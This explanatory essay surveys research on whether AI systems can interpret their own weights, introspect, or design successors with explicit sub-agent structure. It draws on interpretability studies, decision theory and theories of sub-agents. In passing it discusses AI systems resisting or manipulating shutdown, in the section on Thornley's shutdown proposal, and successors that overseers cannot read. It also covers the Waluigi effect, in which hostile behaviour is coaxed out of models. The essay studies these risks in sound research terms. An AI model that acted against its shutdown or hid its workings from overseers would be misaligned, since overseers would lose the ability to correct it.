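# Can an AI system understand its own internal parts, or build successors whose parts are explicit?

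## What it would mean for an AI to read or redesign its own parts

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by an automatic training process. Engineers choose a network's size, its wiring and the data it learns from, but they do not write the procedures it uses to translate a sentence or add two numbers, or any tendencies that influence its decisions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of such networks, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

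Could a capable AI system work out that unwritten structure in itself, or build a successor whose parts are written out and adjustable one at a time? A successor here means any later AI system that an AI designs, trains or modifies, including a changed version of itself.

Whether an AI system can understand its own parts and whether it can build a successor with explicit parts are separate questions, though people usually have to understand a machine before they can rebuild it. Understanding a part is often not enough to change it. According to Barez and colleagues, finding a mechanism inside a network and confirming by experiment that it causes a behaviour does not automatically give reliable control over that behaviour. One reason is the "hydra effect", in which other components take over when someone disables the first. Conversely, a programmer can write payroll software in which every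 rule is open to inspection without knowing how her own brain adds, and an AI system might likewise write a transparent successor while remaining as opaque to itself as before.

### Weights, activations and what training leaves unwritten

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers x, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. One common function replaces negative totals with zero, which gives

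a = max(0, w·x + b).

The weights w and the constant b stay fixed once training ends. The output a is an activation, which the network computes anew for every input. A model's lasting dispositions are therefore encoded in its weights, and its activations make up its state at a given moment. A self-report could describe the dispositions accurately and the current state poorly, or the reverse.

Training a language model starts from weights that do nothing useful. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, word fragment). The training procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The procedure doesn't favour tidy parts, because two arrangements of weights that predict equally well get the same score, even if a person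 could follow only one of them.

The wiring diagram of a transformer, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, does contain named components. Each layer has attention heads, which mostly move information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons, which transforms the information at each position. Both add their outputs to a running total that the next layer takes as input. The diagram specifies only where these components are. What they do is determined during training, and one function may be spread over many components.

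A job usually isn't confined to a single neuron either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, fragments of computer code and proper names, depending on context. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) examined this in small networks trained on artificial data. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that a network with more concepts than neurons can't have a separate neuron for each concept.

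A small example shows how concepts can share neurons. Two neurons whose activations can go below zero can represent three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), three arrows in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. The first neuron responds to all three concepts and the second to two of them. Multiplying the activations by a concept's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results gives a reading of how strongly that concept is present. When only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. Setting negative readings to zero then gives exactly the right answer. When the first two concepts occur together, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the right concepts still show up but at half strength. Sharing causes little error as long as few concepts occur at once, so rare concepts are the natural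 candidates for it.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point to work by Lecomte and others showing that neurons can come to represent several concepts even when the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. Whatever the cause, single neurons are hard to use as controls. Increasing the activation of the first neuron in the example changes the readings for all three concepts. An engineer who wants a part she can adjust with a predictable effect and little effect on the others must look for directions or larger patterns, and an AI system examining itself would have to do the same.

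### Sub-agents and subsystems

A subsystem is any part with its own job. A sub-agent is a subsystem that an observer can also describe as pursuing a goal. In a shop, the till is a subsystem, and a sales assistant on commission is a sub-agent. If the owner moves the commission from shoes to hats, the assistant starts recommending hats, while the till goes on adding up prices.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formally defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm fits this definition because it would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to price, whereas a rock blocking a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

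Thermostats are harder to place. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would carry on switching it on in the cold, so by this definition it is no agent, although the thermostat together with its designers is one, since they would have built it differently. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, instead compare two ways of describing a system, as something that pursues a goal or as a device that maps inputs to outputs, and ask which accounts better for what it does. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

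P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

A thermostat is a borderline case for describing a system by its goal, because "keep the room close to the set temperature" is about as simple as "if the room is colder than that, heat it." The case for a goal description is much stronger for the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because a mechanical account of it is a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

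Whether a trained network counts as an agent depends on the definition. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a learned policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent, although the training process that produced it is. The same network may well be an agent by the standard of Orseau and colleagues. The looser definition, under which an observer's description is enough, allows a search for sub-agents in a finished model to begin, but it needs a guard against triviality. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) observes that any component "pursues" a goal that all outcomes satisfy equally, even though such a goal is useless for predicting what the component will do.

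Their main example is an actor-critic program, a standard design in reinforcement learning (training by reward). The actor picks an action a, and the critic predicts the reward it will bring, y = q(a). The actor tries to make y high, while the critic tries to make the error between y and the true reward r small. Neither part maximises r, yet the program as a whole behaves as if it did. A routine that only recorded rewards for the critic would be a subsystem with no aim of its own. The example shows that a system could correctly describe what it pursues overall and still be wrong about what its parts pursue.

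The actor-critic program also comes close to an explicit agent structure, meaning a design in which the parts, their goals and the rule that combines them are written down. The rule could be a vote, or logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the parts' weighted probability distributions. Nobody has written such a structure into an ordinary language model. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adopts the central hypothesis that larger agents consist of interacting sub-agents with their own preferences. For ordinary language models, this is a conjecture to test.

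### Four routes to self-knowledge

The simplest way for a model to read its own parts is to answer questions about them, using the same computation that produces its other answers and no special training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests this on Claude models with concept injection, which adds a pattern representing a known concept to a model's activations and checks whether the model detects it. Some reports were correct, but the models usually failed.

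Models can also report on their lasting dispositions. In an experiment that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews, researchers set how much a simulated decision-maker cared about each of five attributes by drawing five random numbers between −100 and 100. They then fine-tuned (further trained) models on 5,000 example choices that followed from those numbers, without including the numbers themselves in the training data. When the researchers asked how heavily the models weighted each attribute, the answers correlated with the weights driving their choices at .54 and .50 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Models without the fine-tuning scored .10 and −.01, so guesses based on ordinary preferences do not explain the result.

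A second route is to train a model to report on itself. Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, imagines a medical system that has predicted acid reflux. When a user asks what drove the diagnosis, the model gives a plain-language explanation. Earlier training has pushed its explanations towards agreement with its real decision process. But this training also changes the model, so an explanation that was correct when researchers collected it as a training example may be false by the time the model has been trained to give it.

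An AI system could instead study its own weights as an outside researcher would. Given a copy of its weight file and the means to run code, it could switch components off, record activations and test hypotheses. Its results would then rest on the experiments, and it might have no advantage over anyone else who ran them. Such an advantage is called privileged access, meaning that a model can describe itself better than another model could with the same data and resources. Barez and colleagues report evidence both for and against it. Tools that translate a model's activations into words usually work better when developers build them from a copy of that model than from a different one. However, Song and colleagues found that models predict their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their word choices are, no better than they predict that of other models.

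The remaining option is for an AI system to build a successor that does the same work with more explicit parts. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, could explain its advice by showing the rule it had applied, because its programmers had written the rules. A successor might be explainable in a similar way, at least in part. Researchers already train networks with limits on how many connections or neurons can take part in a computation, hoping to make the internals clearer. But even if the rebuild worked, the system would mainly learn about its successor. What it learned would apply to itself only to the extent that the two work alike inside, and identical answers would not prove that they do.

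### Interpretable to itself, interpretable to people

Researchers can sometimes read a network's internal workings when the network itself cannot. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum while a parallel path works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text that people had written, but had to work out for itself how to do it.

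Google DeepMind's *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse case. The researchers froze a small language model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, and added one invented word to its vocabulary. They trained only the numbers that represent that word, until using it to request an answer produced a single sentence. Then they asked the model for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack", which English speakers don't use to mean short. Yet when they asked the ordinary model for "a lack answer", the average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

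This trial was informal and tested only one word, and a word that shortens answers is very different from an account of a motive. But it does show that a model's own label for something it has learned can affect models' behavior while meaning nothing to a human reader. Barez and colleagues allow for this by defining a concept as something that need not have a natural human description. Similarly, a successor's parts might be explicit to the AI system that designed them but unintelligible to the people responsible for overseeing the successor.

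### Three tests for a self-description

The most basic test is accuracy: does the description match what is there? Claude's account of its addition fails at this point.

A model can describe itself accurately without looking inward, so the next test is whether the description would have changed if the internal state had been different. Lindsey calls this grounding and gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer-based language model because it learned to in training, without inspecting its architecture. The five random preferences raise a similar doubt, because fine-tuning might have stored a separate fact about them, which the model later recalled like any other fact. Introspection, in the sense that matters here, requires a report about an internal state to depend causally on that state, and not only on the input or on general knowledge.

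Training can easily fail to make a model's self-report depend on the state it describes. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that straightforward training on self-reports leads to "causal bypass", in which the report relies on signals that merely correlate with its subject. Training on values that the researchers had altered gave more accurate reports, particularly on data unlike the training data. A report also has to depend on the right state. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that models' numerical ratings of their own states moved when researchers pushed the activations in an emotional direction, but were not specific to the state that the question named.

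The last test is intervention, which checks whether changing the described part changes behaviour as the description predicts. When Claude answers that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin, researchers can see a step that represents Texas. Anthropic replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, and the answer became Sacramento. Hewitt and colleagues ran a verbal version of the test by replacing an invented word with the model's own description of it. For a word that made the model give single-sentence answers, the description closed 98% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the target. For a word that made the model use "like" more often, the description closed only 32% of the gap, although the invented word itself had closed all of it.

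None of these tests can replace the others. Suppose developers train a model to recite a diagram of its own circuits. At first the diagram is accurate, and interventions on the circuits confirm it. Further training then changes the circuits, but the model keeps reciting the old diagram. A system that modifies itself would constantly face this problem. A successor's written plan can also go out of date, and it must pass a stricter intervention test, because adjusting a separately tunable part must produce the predicted change and leave the other parts mostly unchanged.

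## When a single agent can be split into sub-agents

A system can describe its sub-agents correctly only if there is a fact about which sub-agents it has. There may be no such fact, because theorists have at least two ways to split one agent into several. They can treat preferences with gaps as the decisions of a committee, or treat a probability distribution as a weighted combination of other distributions.

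### A committee in which everyone has a veto

An agent has incomplete preferences if it leaves some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. For example, a diner with a pepperoni pizza might refuse to swap it for a mushroom one, though she would also have refused the reverse swap if she had started with mushroom. She would trade a plain cheese pizza for either of them, and either of them for a pizza with both toppings. If she found pepperoni and mushroom equally good, she would trade pepperoni for mushroom plus a penny, but she refuses that trade too.

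A utility function gives each option a score, which the agent tries to make as high as possible. No utility function fits her choices, because it would have to give pepperoni the same score as both mushroom and mushroom plus a penny, even though she prefers mushroom with the penny to mushroom without it.

In 2019 John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, proposed describing an agent that won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, as a committee. One member wants pepperoni and is indifferent to mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and is indifferent to pepperoni. Their scores, with the pepperoni member's first, are (0, 0) for cheese, (1, 0) for pepperoni, (0, 1) for mushroom and (1, 1) for both toppings. The committee accepts a swap only if nobody's score falls and somebody's rises. Swapping pepperoni for mushroom lowers the pepperoni member's score, so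 that member vetoes it, and the mushroom member vetoes the reverse. This works for any finite set of options as long as the preferences contain no cycles, though complicated preferences may need more members.

Wentworth was originally interested in financial markets. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) recount his earlier argument that a market of utility-maximising traders can be impossible to exploit even if the market itself doesn't maximise any utility function, because which trades it will accept depends on the path it has taken.

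A committee that fits an agent's choices may not be the one actually inside the agent. Suppose both members like both toppings, but one prefers pepperoni to mushroom and the other prefers mushroom to pepperoni. This committee accepts and refuses exactly the same swaps among the four pizzas as the committee whose members each care about only one topping.

Adding uncertainty makes the membership even less definite. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau takes a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty and drops the requirement to rank every pair of options. The remaining axioms yield a convex set of expected utilities instead of a single one. Any weighted average of two functions in a convex set also belongs to the set, so a set with more than one function has infinitely many. The preferences determine the set, but they don't pick out a few of its functions as the real members.

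### Why the members might merge

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a committee of this kind has a reason to give up its vetoes. In their example, two people called John and David share a pizza and give the toppings these scores:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive a few random offers to replace the pizza they have, and either can refuse. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore end the evening with mushroom even though they could have reached pepperoni by accepting anchovy first.

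Before the offers begin, John and David could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy and David gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. To keep the deal fair, they draw lots to decide whether each promise takes effect, with the odds set so that anchovy comes up as often as before. Suppose that without the contract they would end up with mushroom 40% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 30%. If the contract moves 10 percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni, they end up with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%. John's average score rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and David's from 1.9 to 2.0.

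The argument applies whenever an agent prefers B to A but can't rank C against either. A suitable lottery over new preferences then shifts some probability from A to B and leaves C's probability unchanged. Preferences without any such triple already fit a utility function. So only a utility maximiser has no reason to revise its preferences, and a committee able to bind or rewrite itself would end up with one ranking. If both of their promises took effect, John and David would rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, and an observer who met them afterwards couldn't tell that there had been two parties.

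Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous one. John and David have to agree on which offers are likely, since otherwise there may be no odds that both accept. They also look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer might do the looking ahead instead, by setting a short-sighted system's preferences in advance, or that a training process might have the same effect.

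### Keeping the gaps without paying for them

The dispute matters for the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI systems that people can switch off. An agent with no preference between being shut down sooner or later has no reason to spend resources on pressing the shutdown button or protecting it. If agents with incomplete preferences tend to complete them, this safeguard would gradually disappear.

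Thornley replied that the contract only helps agents who follow a short-sighted veto rule, and proposed a different rule. The agent rules out any sequence of trades if another available sequence is better for at least one member and worse for none, by their scores. It then chooses freely among the rest. Suppose John and David have mushroom and know that they can trade it for anchovy and then trade the anchovy for pepperoni. Keeping the mushroom is worse for both than ending with pepperoni, so the rule excludes it. They accept the anchovy and then either keep it or trade it for pepperoni. The contract can't improve on either outcome, and anchovy and pepperoni remain unranked.

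Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which trades will come later. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain future trade as a lottery and compare lotteries. An agent that is entirely unaware of a future trade may do worse than it could have, but it never finds out, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Thornley conceded that his rule doesn't make an agent preserve the gaps in its preferences. The agent gains nothing by filling them in, but it doesn't obviously lose anything either.

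Petersen (2023) formalised the reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The agent again compares whole plans and discards any that are strictly worse than another. It may pick any remaining plan that was not strictly worse than an alternative at an earlier step. Petersen proves that this agent can't be forced into a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects the outcome. This contradicts the general claim that only a utility maximiser can avoid foreseeable losses.

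Another worry is that an agent might fill the gaps in its preferences through the choices it happens to make, so that after enough decisions it behaves like a utility maximiser anyway. Petersen calls this trammelling and proves a limit on it. Suppose the agent can rank soups against soups, pasta dishes against pasta dishes and desserts against desserts, but can't compare dishes across the groups. However many unforeseen choices it faces, its choice always stays open between at least three dishes. The theorem assumes that comparability carries over from one pair to the next and that no chance events intervene.

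For choices that the agent foresees, the case against trammelling is conceptual. Petersen describes a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it doesn't follow that it preferred the hay. Commenting on the result, Wentworth was not persuaded that this helps with shutdown, which depends on whether the system acts on the button after it has settled on a plan. Petersen replied that you can't tell from the plan an agent chooses which others it would have accepted, and that Thornley's proposal adds conditions to govern what the agent does.

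Whether a committee survives therefore depends on how its members decide. Someone designing a successor with explicit parts could give it a far-sighted decision rule. The theorems don't predict which rule ordinary training would produce, or whether a planner that noticed its own competing motives would merge them.

### Agents as probability distributions

Language models assign probabilities to possible next words, and *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, by Su Hyeong Lee, Risi Kondor and Richard Ngo, bases its theory of sub-agents on those probabilities. The theory defines an agent as a probability distribution P over a finite set of outcomes, and the agent's utility for an outcome o as log P(o). An agent that gives high probability to pictures of cats therefore counts as wanting to see cats.

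The choice of utility follows how language models learn, since training raises the log probability of the text that came next. But predicting something is not the same as wanting it. The theory takes the link between the two from active inference, a school of thought in neuroscience that describes action as making one's own predictions come true. A reader who rejects that link can still accept the mathematics as a theory of how predictions combine.

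To combine several agents, the theory takes a weighted sum of their utilities and turns the total back into probabilities. This is logarithmic pooling:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z.

The weights β are non-negative and sum to one, and Z rescales the result so that the probabilities also sum to one. Language models do something similar in their last step, where they add up scores for each possible word and convert the totals into probabilities. Lee, Kondor and Ngo point out that any way of dividing those scores into a sum corresponds to a logarithmic pool. The theory therefore applies widely, but the scores can be divided in infinitely many ways, and most of the resulting pieces would have no distinct function in the network.

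### When every member gains from pooling

An agent gains from joining a pool if its expected utility is higher under the pool's probabilities than under its own. With only two outcomes, two agents with different beliefs can't both gain. If an agent gives the first outcome probability x and the pool gives it p, the agent's gain is

(p − x) × log[x / (1 − x)].

An agent gains only if pooling raises the probability of the outcome it already favours. Let x be the probability of the first outcome. The pooled x always lies between the two agents' values, so pooling raises x for one agent and lowers it for the other. For both to gain, the agent with the lower x would have to favour the first outcome and the agent with the higher x would have to favour the second, which is impossible. For example, if the agents give the first outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, an equal-weight pool gives it about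 0.79, so the second agent gains and the first loses.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that compromise becomes possible with three or more outcomes, because there are then groups of any size in which every member gains. For example, take two agents with the probabilities (0.7, 0.299, 0.001) and (0.7, 0.001, 0.299). Both favour the first outcome, and each nearly rules out the other's second choice. Their equal-weight pool is about (0.953, 0.024, 0.024), and each agent's expected utility rises from about −0.62 to −0.53.

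Linear pooling, which takes an ordinary weighted average of the probabilities, never allows this. Averaging the same two agents gives (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), and their expected utility falls to about −1.47. The reason lies in a formula for agent i's gain:

gain = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ).

H measures how uncertain a distribution is, and KL, which is never negative, measures how far the pool is from the agent's own distribution. So an agent gains only if the pool is less uncertain than the agent is. But a linear pool is an average of its members' distributions, and an average is at least as uncertain as its members are on average. At least one member is therefore no more uncertain than the pool and can't gain. Lee, Kondor and Ngo compare linear pooling to choosing a dictator by lottery, which is bad for anyone whose opponent might win.

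Logarithmic pooling doesn't guarantee that every agent gains either. For some groups, no set of positive weights makes all the agents better off. An agent made of sub-agents can also gain from pooling while one of its sub-agents loses, much as a union can win a deal that leaves some of its members worse off.

### Bringing out an opposed persona in order to suppress it

Lee, Kondor and Ngo apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier for users to coax hostile behaviour out of it. The effect is named after a rival of the Nintendo character Luigi. In the theory, the helpful Luigi and the hostile Waluigi are two members of a pool. Each has a profile v, which is how far its log probability for each outcome lies above or below the average under the pool. Two profiles are opposed if their product, averaged over the outcomes, is negative.

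Suppose training increases Luigi's weight by δ while the model's overall behaviour may change by at most a small amount ε. If δ is large enough, other changes must cancel part of Luigi's influence. In the simplest case, where Waluigi is the only opposed member, and leaving out a small error term, Waluigi's weight must rise by at least

(δ‖v_L‖² − ε‖v_L‖) / |⟨v_W, v_L⟩|.

Here ‖v_L‖ is the size of Luigi's profile and ⟨v_W, v_L⟩ is the averaged product of the two profiles. With a size of 1, a product of −0.5, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.04, Waluigi's weight increases by at least 0.12. Since the weights must sum to one, other members must lose at least 0.22 in total. This case requires those members to be neutral towards Luigi. If the weight comes from other benevolent members instead, their lost weight can offset Luigi's increase, and Waluigi's weight may not need to grow.

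A companion theorem compares two ways to make a harmful outcome less likely. One reinforces Luigi directly. The other first brings out Waluigi, so that training can then suppress this opposed component. For the same small amount of change, the second method reduces the probability of harm by strictly more.

This theorem assumes a finite set of outcomes, small changes and a pool that contains the opposed member. It doesn't show that developers would make a real chatbot safer by first training it to be hostile. Lee, Kondor and Ngo call the analysis a theoretical baseline and say its personas need not correspond to any identifiable circuit in a trained network.

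### One output, many possible sets of sub-agents

According to another theorem by Lee, Kondor and Ngo, any agent that gives every outcome some probability is the logarithmic pool of any number of distinct sub-agents, from two upwards. Take two pairs of agents, each with equal weights:

| | First member | Second member | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | (0.363, 0.274, 0.363) |
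| Pair B | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.225, 0.214, 0.562) | (0.363, 0.274, 0.363) |

For Pair A, the square roots of the products are √0.07, √0.04 and √0.07, or about 0.265, 0.2 and 0.265. Dividing each by their sum, 0.729, gives the pool. Pair B has the same pool, up to rounding, but quite different members. In Pair A, the members are mirror images, and one strongly favours the first outcome while the other strongly favours the third. In Pair B, one member mildly favours the first outcome and the other leans towards the third.

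Any distribution P₁ that gives every outcome a nonzero probability can be the first member of such a pair. Dividing the square of each pool probability by the matching probability in P₁, then rescaling the results to sum to 1, gives the second member. Someone who sees only the pool's probabilities can't tell which pair produced them, or whether any pair did.

Accepting only sub-agents that gain from being together would exclude both pairs here, since all four members are worse off in the pool than on their own. In other cases, it would still leave more than one possible split. Lee, Kondor and Ngo show that an agent's gain changes smoothly as its probabilities change. So if both members of a pair gain, an observer can change one member's probabilities slightly and recalculate the other's, and both will still gain.

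Watching the system in many situations doesn't settle the question by itself, because the same trick works separately in each one. It helps only with a further assumption, such as that each sub-agent keeps the same simple goal throughout. Such an assumption may be reasonable, but it needs to be defended, because it is what rules out the alternatives.

### Evidence that could tell the possibilities apart

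Pair A and Pair B give different probabilities once someone changes the weights. If the first member's weight rises from ½ to ¾, the probability of the first outcome becomes about 54% for Pair A and 43% for Pair B. Switching off the second member would make it 70% for Pair A and 50% for Pair B. An experimenter who could adjust the weights but didn't know their values would learn less, because many different pairs produce the same range of mixtures. Running one member alone would remove that ambiguity. These tests all require locating the members inside the system first, which is an empirical question about actual networks.

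Even a part that someone can switch off may be only a subsystem. To show that it pursues a goal, an experimenter has to find out why it acts as it does. Under the causal definition from Kenton and colleagues, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects, and they give a procedure for testing this. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Choosing right gets it the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left 30%.

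The experimenter now moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse seeking the cheese switches to the left, while a clockwork mouse built to turn right keeps turning right. The cheese-seeking mouse should also reverse its choice if the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the opposite way from the one it chose.

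A further experiment tests whether the mouse values its position for its own sake. The experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such experiments to label some variables as decisions and others as goals, and then groups decisions that share a goal into one agent.

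How many sub-agents the algorithm finds depends on what the experimenter measures. Suppose a shopping assistant has one part that looks for low prices and another for fast delivery. If the experimenter records only the final recommendation, she sees a single decision that responds to both goals, and the algorithm reports one agent that values both. To find two agents, she has to record what each part proposes before the system combines the proposals. She can then check whether a change in delivery times affects only the delivery part's proposals. The algorithm would count two parts with the same goal as one agent, however separate their machinery was.

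The algorithm's guarantee of finding the right agents depends on strong assumptions. Every agent must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way she likes. The basic version also tests each pair of variables repeatedly, holding the others fixed at each possible combination of values in turn. Ten yes-or-no variables can require 23,040 comparisons, although Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient methods exist. A trained network has far too many weights to test this way, so someone would first have to group its workings into a manageable number of candidate parts.

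*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the algorithm because its result depends on how the experimenter draws the causal model. In the mouse example, it finds an agent only if the model has separate variables for the rules behind each event, even though a model without them is essentially equivalent. The algorithm also assumes that some variables in the model stand for the agents' utilities. The paper proposes a measure that uses ordinary causal models and gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes or no.

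Frozen weights can also keep a part from learning over repeated trials, so it may fail the mouse test even though training shaped it to pursue something. Language models may be easier to test, since an experimenter can describe the new circumstances in the prompt and see whether a part responds. But a response would show only that the part adapts to changes described in the prompt. It might not adapt to changes it had to discover for itself.

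An AI system would face the same obstacles in identifying its own sub-agents. Its past answers would be consistent with Pair A, Pair B and countless other pairs, so it would have to experiment on its own internals.

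## Whether a capable planner would work out its own motives

In *Value Formation*, Thane Ruthenis (2022) argues that a capable planner would have a reason to run experiments on its own internals, because understanding its own habits would improve its plans. The argument is a chain of informal steps about an idealised system, and no experiment supports it directly.

### From separate habits to a general planner

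The model starts with a system that training has filled with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that use part of a situation to recommend an action. For example, a system trained on many tasks, including chess, might have a chess heuristic that uses only the facts about the board to recommend a move. Ruthenis assumes that the heuristics together are far better than chance but still mediocre, earning perhaps half of the available reward.

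Training works in small steps, each of which has to improve performance immediately. Ruthenis expects these steps to give the habits a shared model of the world. A cat in the room changes the odds of a mouse, so a cat detector and a mouse detector both predict better if they pool their information. Ruthenis also expects the habits to share a channel that carries each one's activation strength, a number for how strongly the current situation triggers it. When habits recommend incompatible actions, the one with the highest number prevails. The habits needn't use the same scale. If the chess habit's strength runs from 0 to 10 and the message-answering habit's from 30 to 500, a message will always interrupt the game.

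Nothing so far makes the habits readable. The rest of the system needs only the chess habit's move and its strength.

Fixed habits fail when circumstances vary too much, so Ruthenis supposes that training eventually adds a general planner. The planner takes the world model and a problem, such as getting milk in the fridge by six o'clock, stated as a list of quantities and their desired values. It returns the actions that would bring the quantities as close as possible to those values.

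Training may not give the planner the problem of maximizing the reward, because the world model may contain nothing that corresponds to the reward, just as Stone Age people had no concept of the genes that evolution was selecting. A planner that bypassed the habits would also lose the experience they encode. The chess habit, for example, encodes a great deal of experience about which moves work, none of which is in the world model. Performance would therefore fall at first, and a training process that accepts only immediate improvements would never make the change.

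### How the planner would study a habit

At this stage the chess habit's recommendations reach the planner as hunches. Training could rework every habit until the planner can read it, but each habit would need many separate changes. Training could also make the planner better at working out what habits do, which would help with all of them at once. Ruthenis thinks improving the planner would be faster.

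The planner would begin by collecting statistics. It might find that the chess habit is active whenever a board is in view, gets much stronger when the king is in danger, and competes with the message habit. Planning already requires it to imagine situations that haven't happened, so it would then imagine a position, feed it to the habit and see which move the habit produces. The move stays the same if the planner changes the colour of the pieces or removes the prize money, but changes if it shifts one rook.

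The planner infers a goal from these results, which the model represents as one quantity in the world model and a target value for it. For the chess habit, the quantity is the result of the game and the target is a win. This goal summarizes the habit better than reward would, even though the habit exists only because wins brought reward. The habit's machinery deals only with the board, so it influences the result of the game much more reliably than the reward, which depends on many other things.

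Once the goal is in the world model, the planner can use it in situations that would never trigger the habit. Ruthenis gives the example of someone who becomes alert when she hears crunching sounds in a forest at night. The reflex helps only when there is a sound. If she realises that it protects her from ambush, she can camp away from a noisy waterfall, warn her child and watch the long grass. In the same way, a planner that knows what its chess habit is for can study an opponent the day before, when there is no board to trigger the habit.

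### Merging the goals

The planner now has a written list of what its habits are for. That list would already answer much of the question about self-knowledge, but Ruthenis expects the planner to go on to "value compilation", where it combines the goals into one objective, or at least a much shorter list. One reason is that if different habits took turns directing the planner, it would keep undoing its own work, the kind of loss that the contract between John and David was meant to prevent. A long list is also slow to consult, and a general goal still gives guidance where none of the specific habits apply.

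Compilation repeats the earlier inference one level up. Suppose the system also has a habit of winning quizzes, and wins at both chess and quizzes raise its place in a league. The planner notices that the two goals together keep its league position high and concludes that this was their purpose. The new goal is about as strong as the two old ones combined, and the planner stops caring about them for their own sake. If the league then awards more points for two quick draws than for one long win, the system will agree to draws in positions where the old habit would have led it to play on for a win. Ruthenis compares this to a man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows, decides that he really values status, and from then on would happily swap the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne.

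Some goals share no common purpose. Ruthenis's example is a person's taste in fruit and her views on the Oxford comma. The planner keeps such goals separate and, if they compete, trades them off by their activation strengths. It can also break a compiled goal back into its parts. A man whose wish to smoke conflicts with his health might discover that this wish combined a wish to relax with a wish to look cool, and that a stylish fidget toy would satisfy both. This also helps when the object of a goal turns out not to exist. Someone who loses her faith might recall that she wanted a community and look for one elsewhere.

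This process ends in what Ruthenis calls a wrapper-mind, a general problem-solver attached to one fixed goal. nostalgebraist (2022) opposes this picture of advanced AI in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*. If the wrapper-mind picture is right, self-knowledge would not lead to a lasting explicit agent structure. The planner would write out the goals of its parts and then dissolve most of them into something else, keeping the chess habit only as a skill.

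### Whether habits have simple goals

A planner can infer a goal from its habits only if a short description fits them. When a commenter asked whether a single heuristic could cover all of chess, Ruthenis agreed that in practice there would be many. That makes the inference harder, because a memorised opening, a feel for pawn structure and a checkmating routine might each look like a preference for certain arrangements of pieces. The planner would have to group them correctly before it could infer the goal "win the game".

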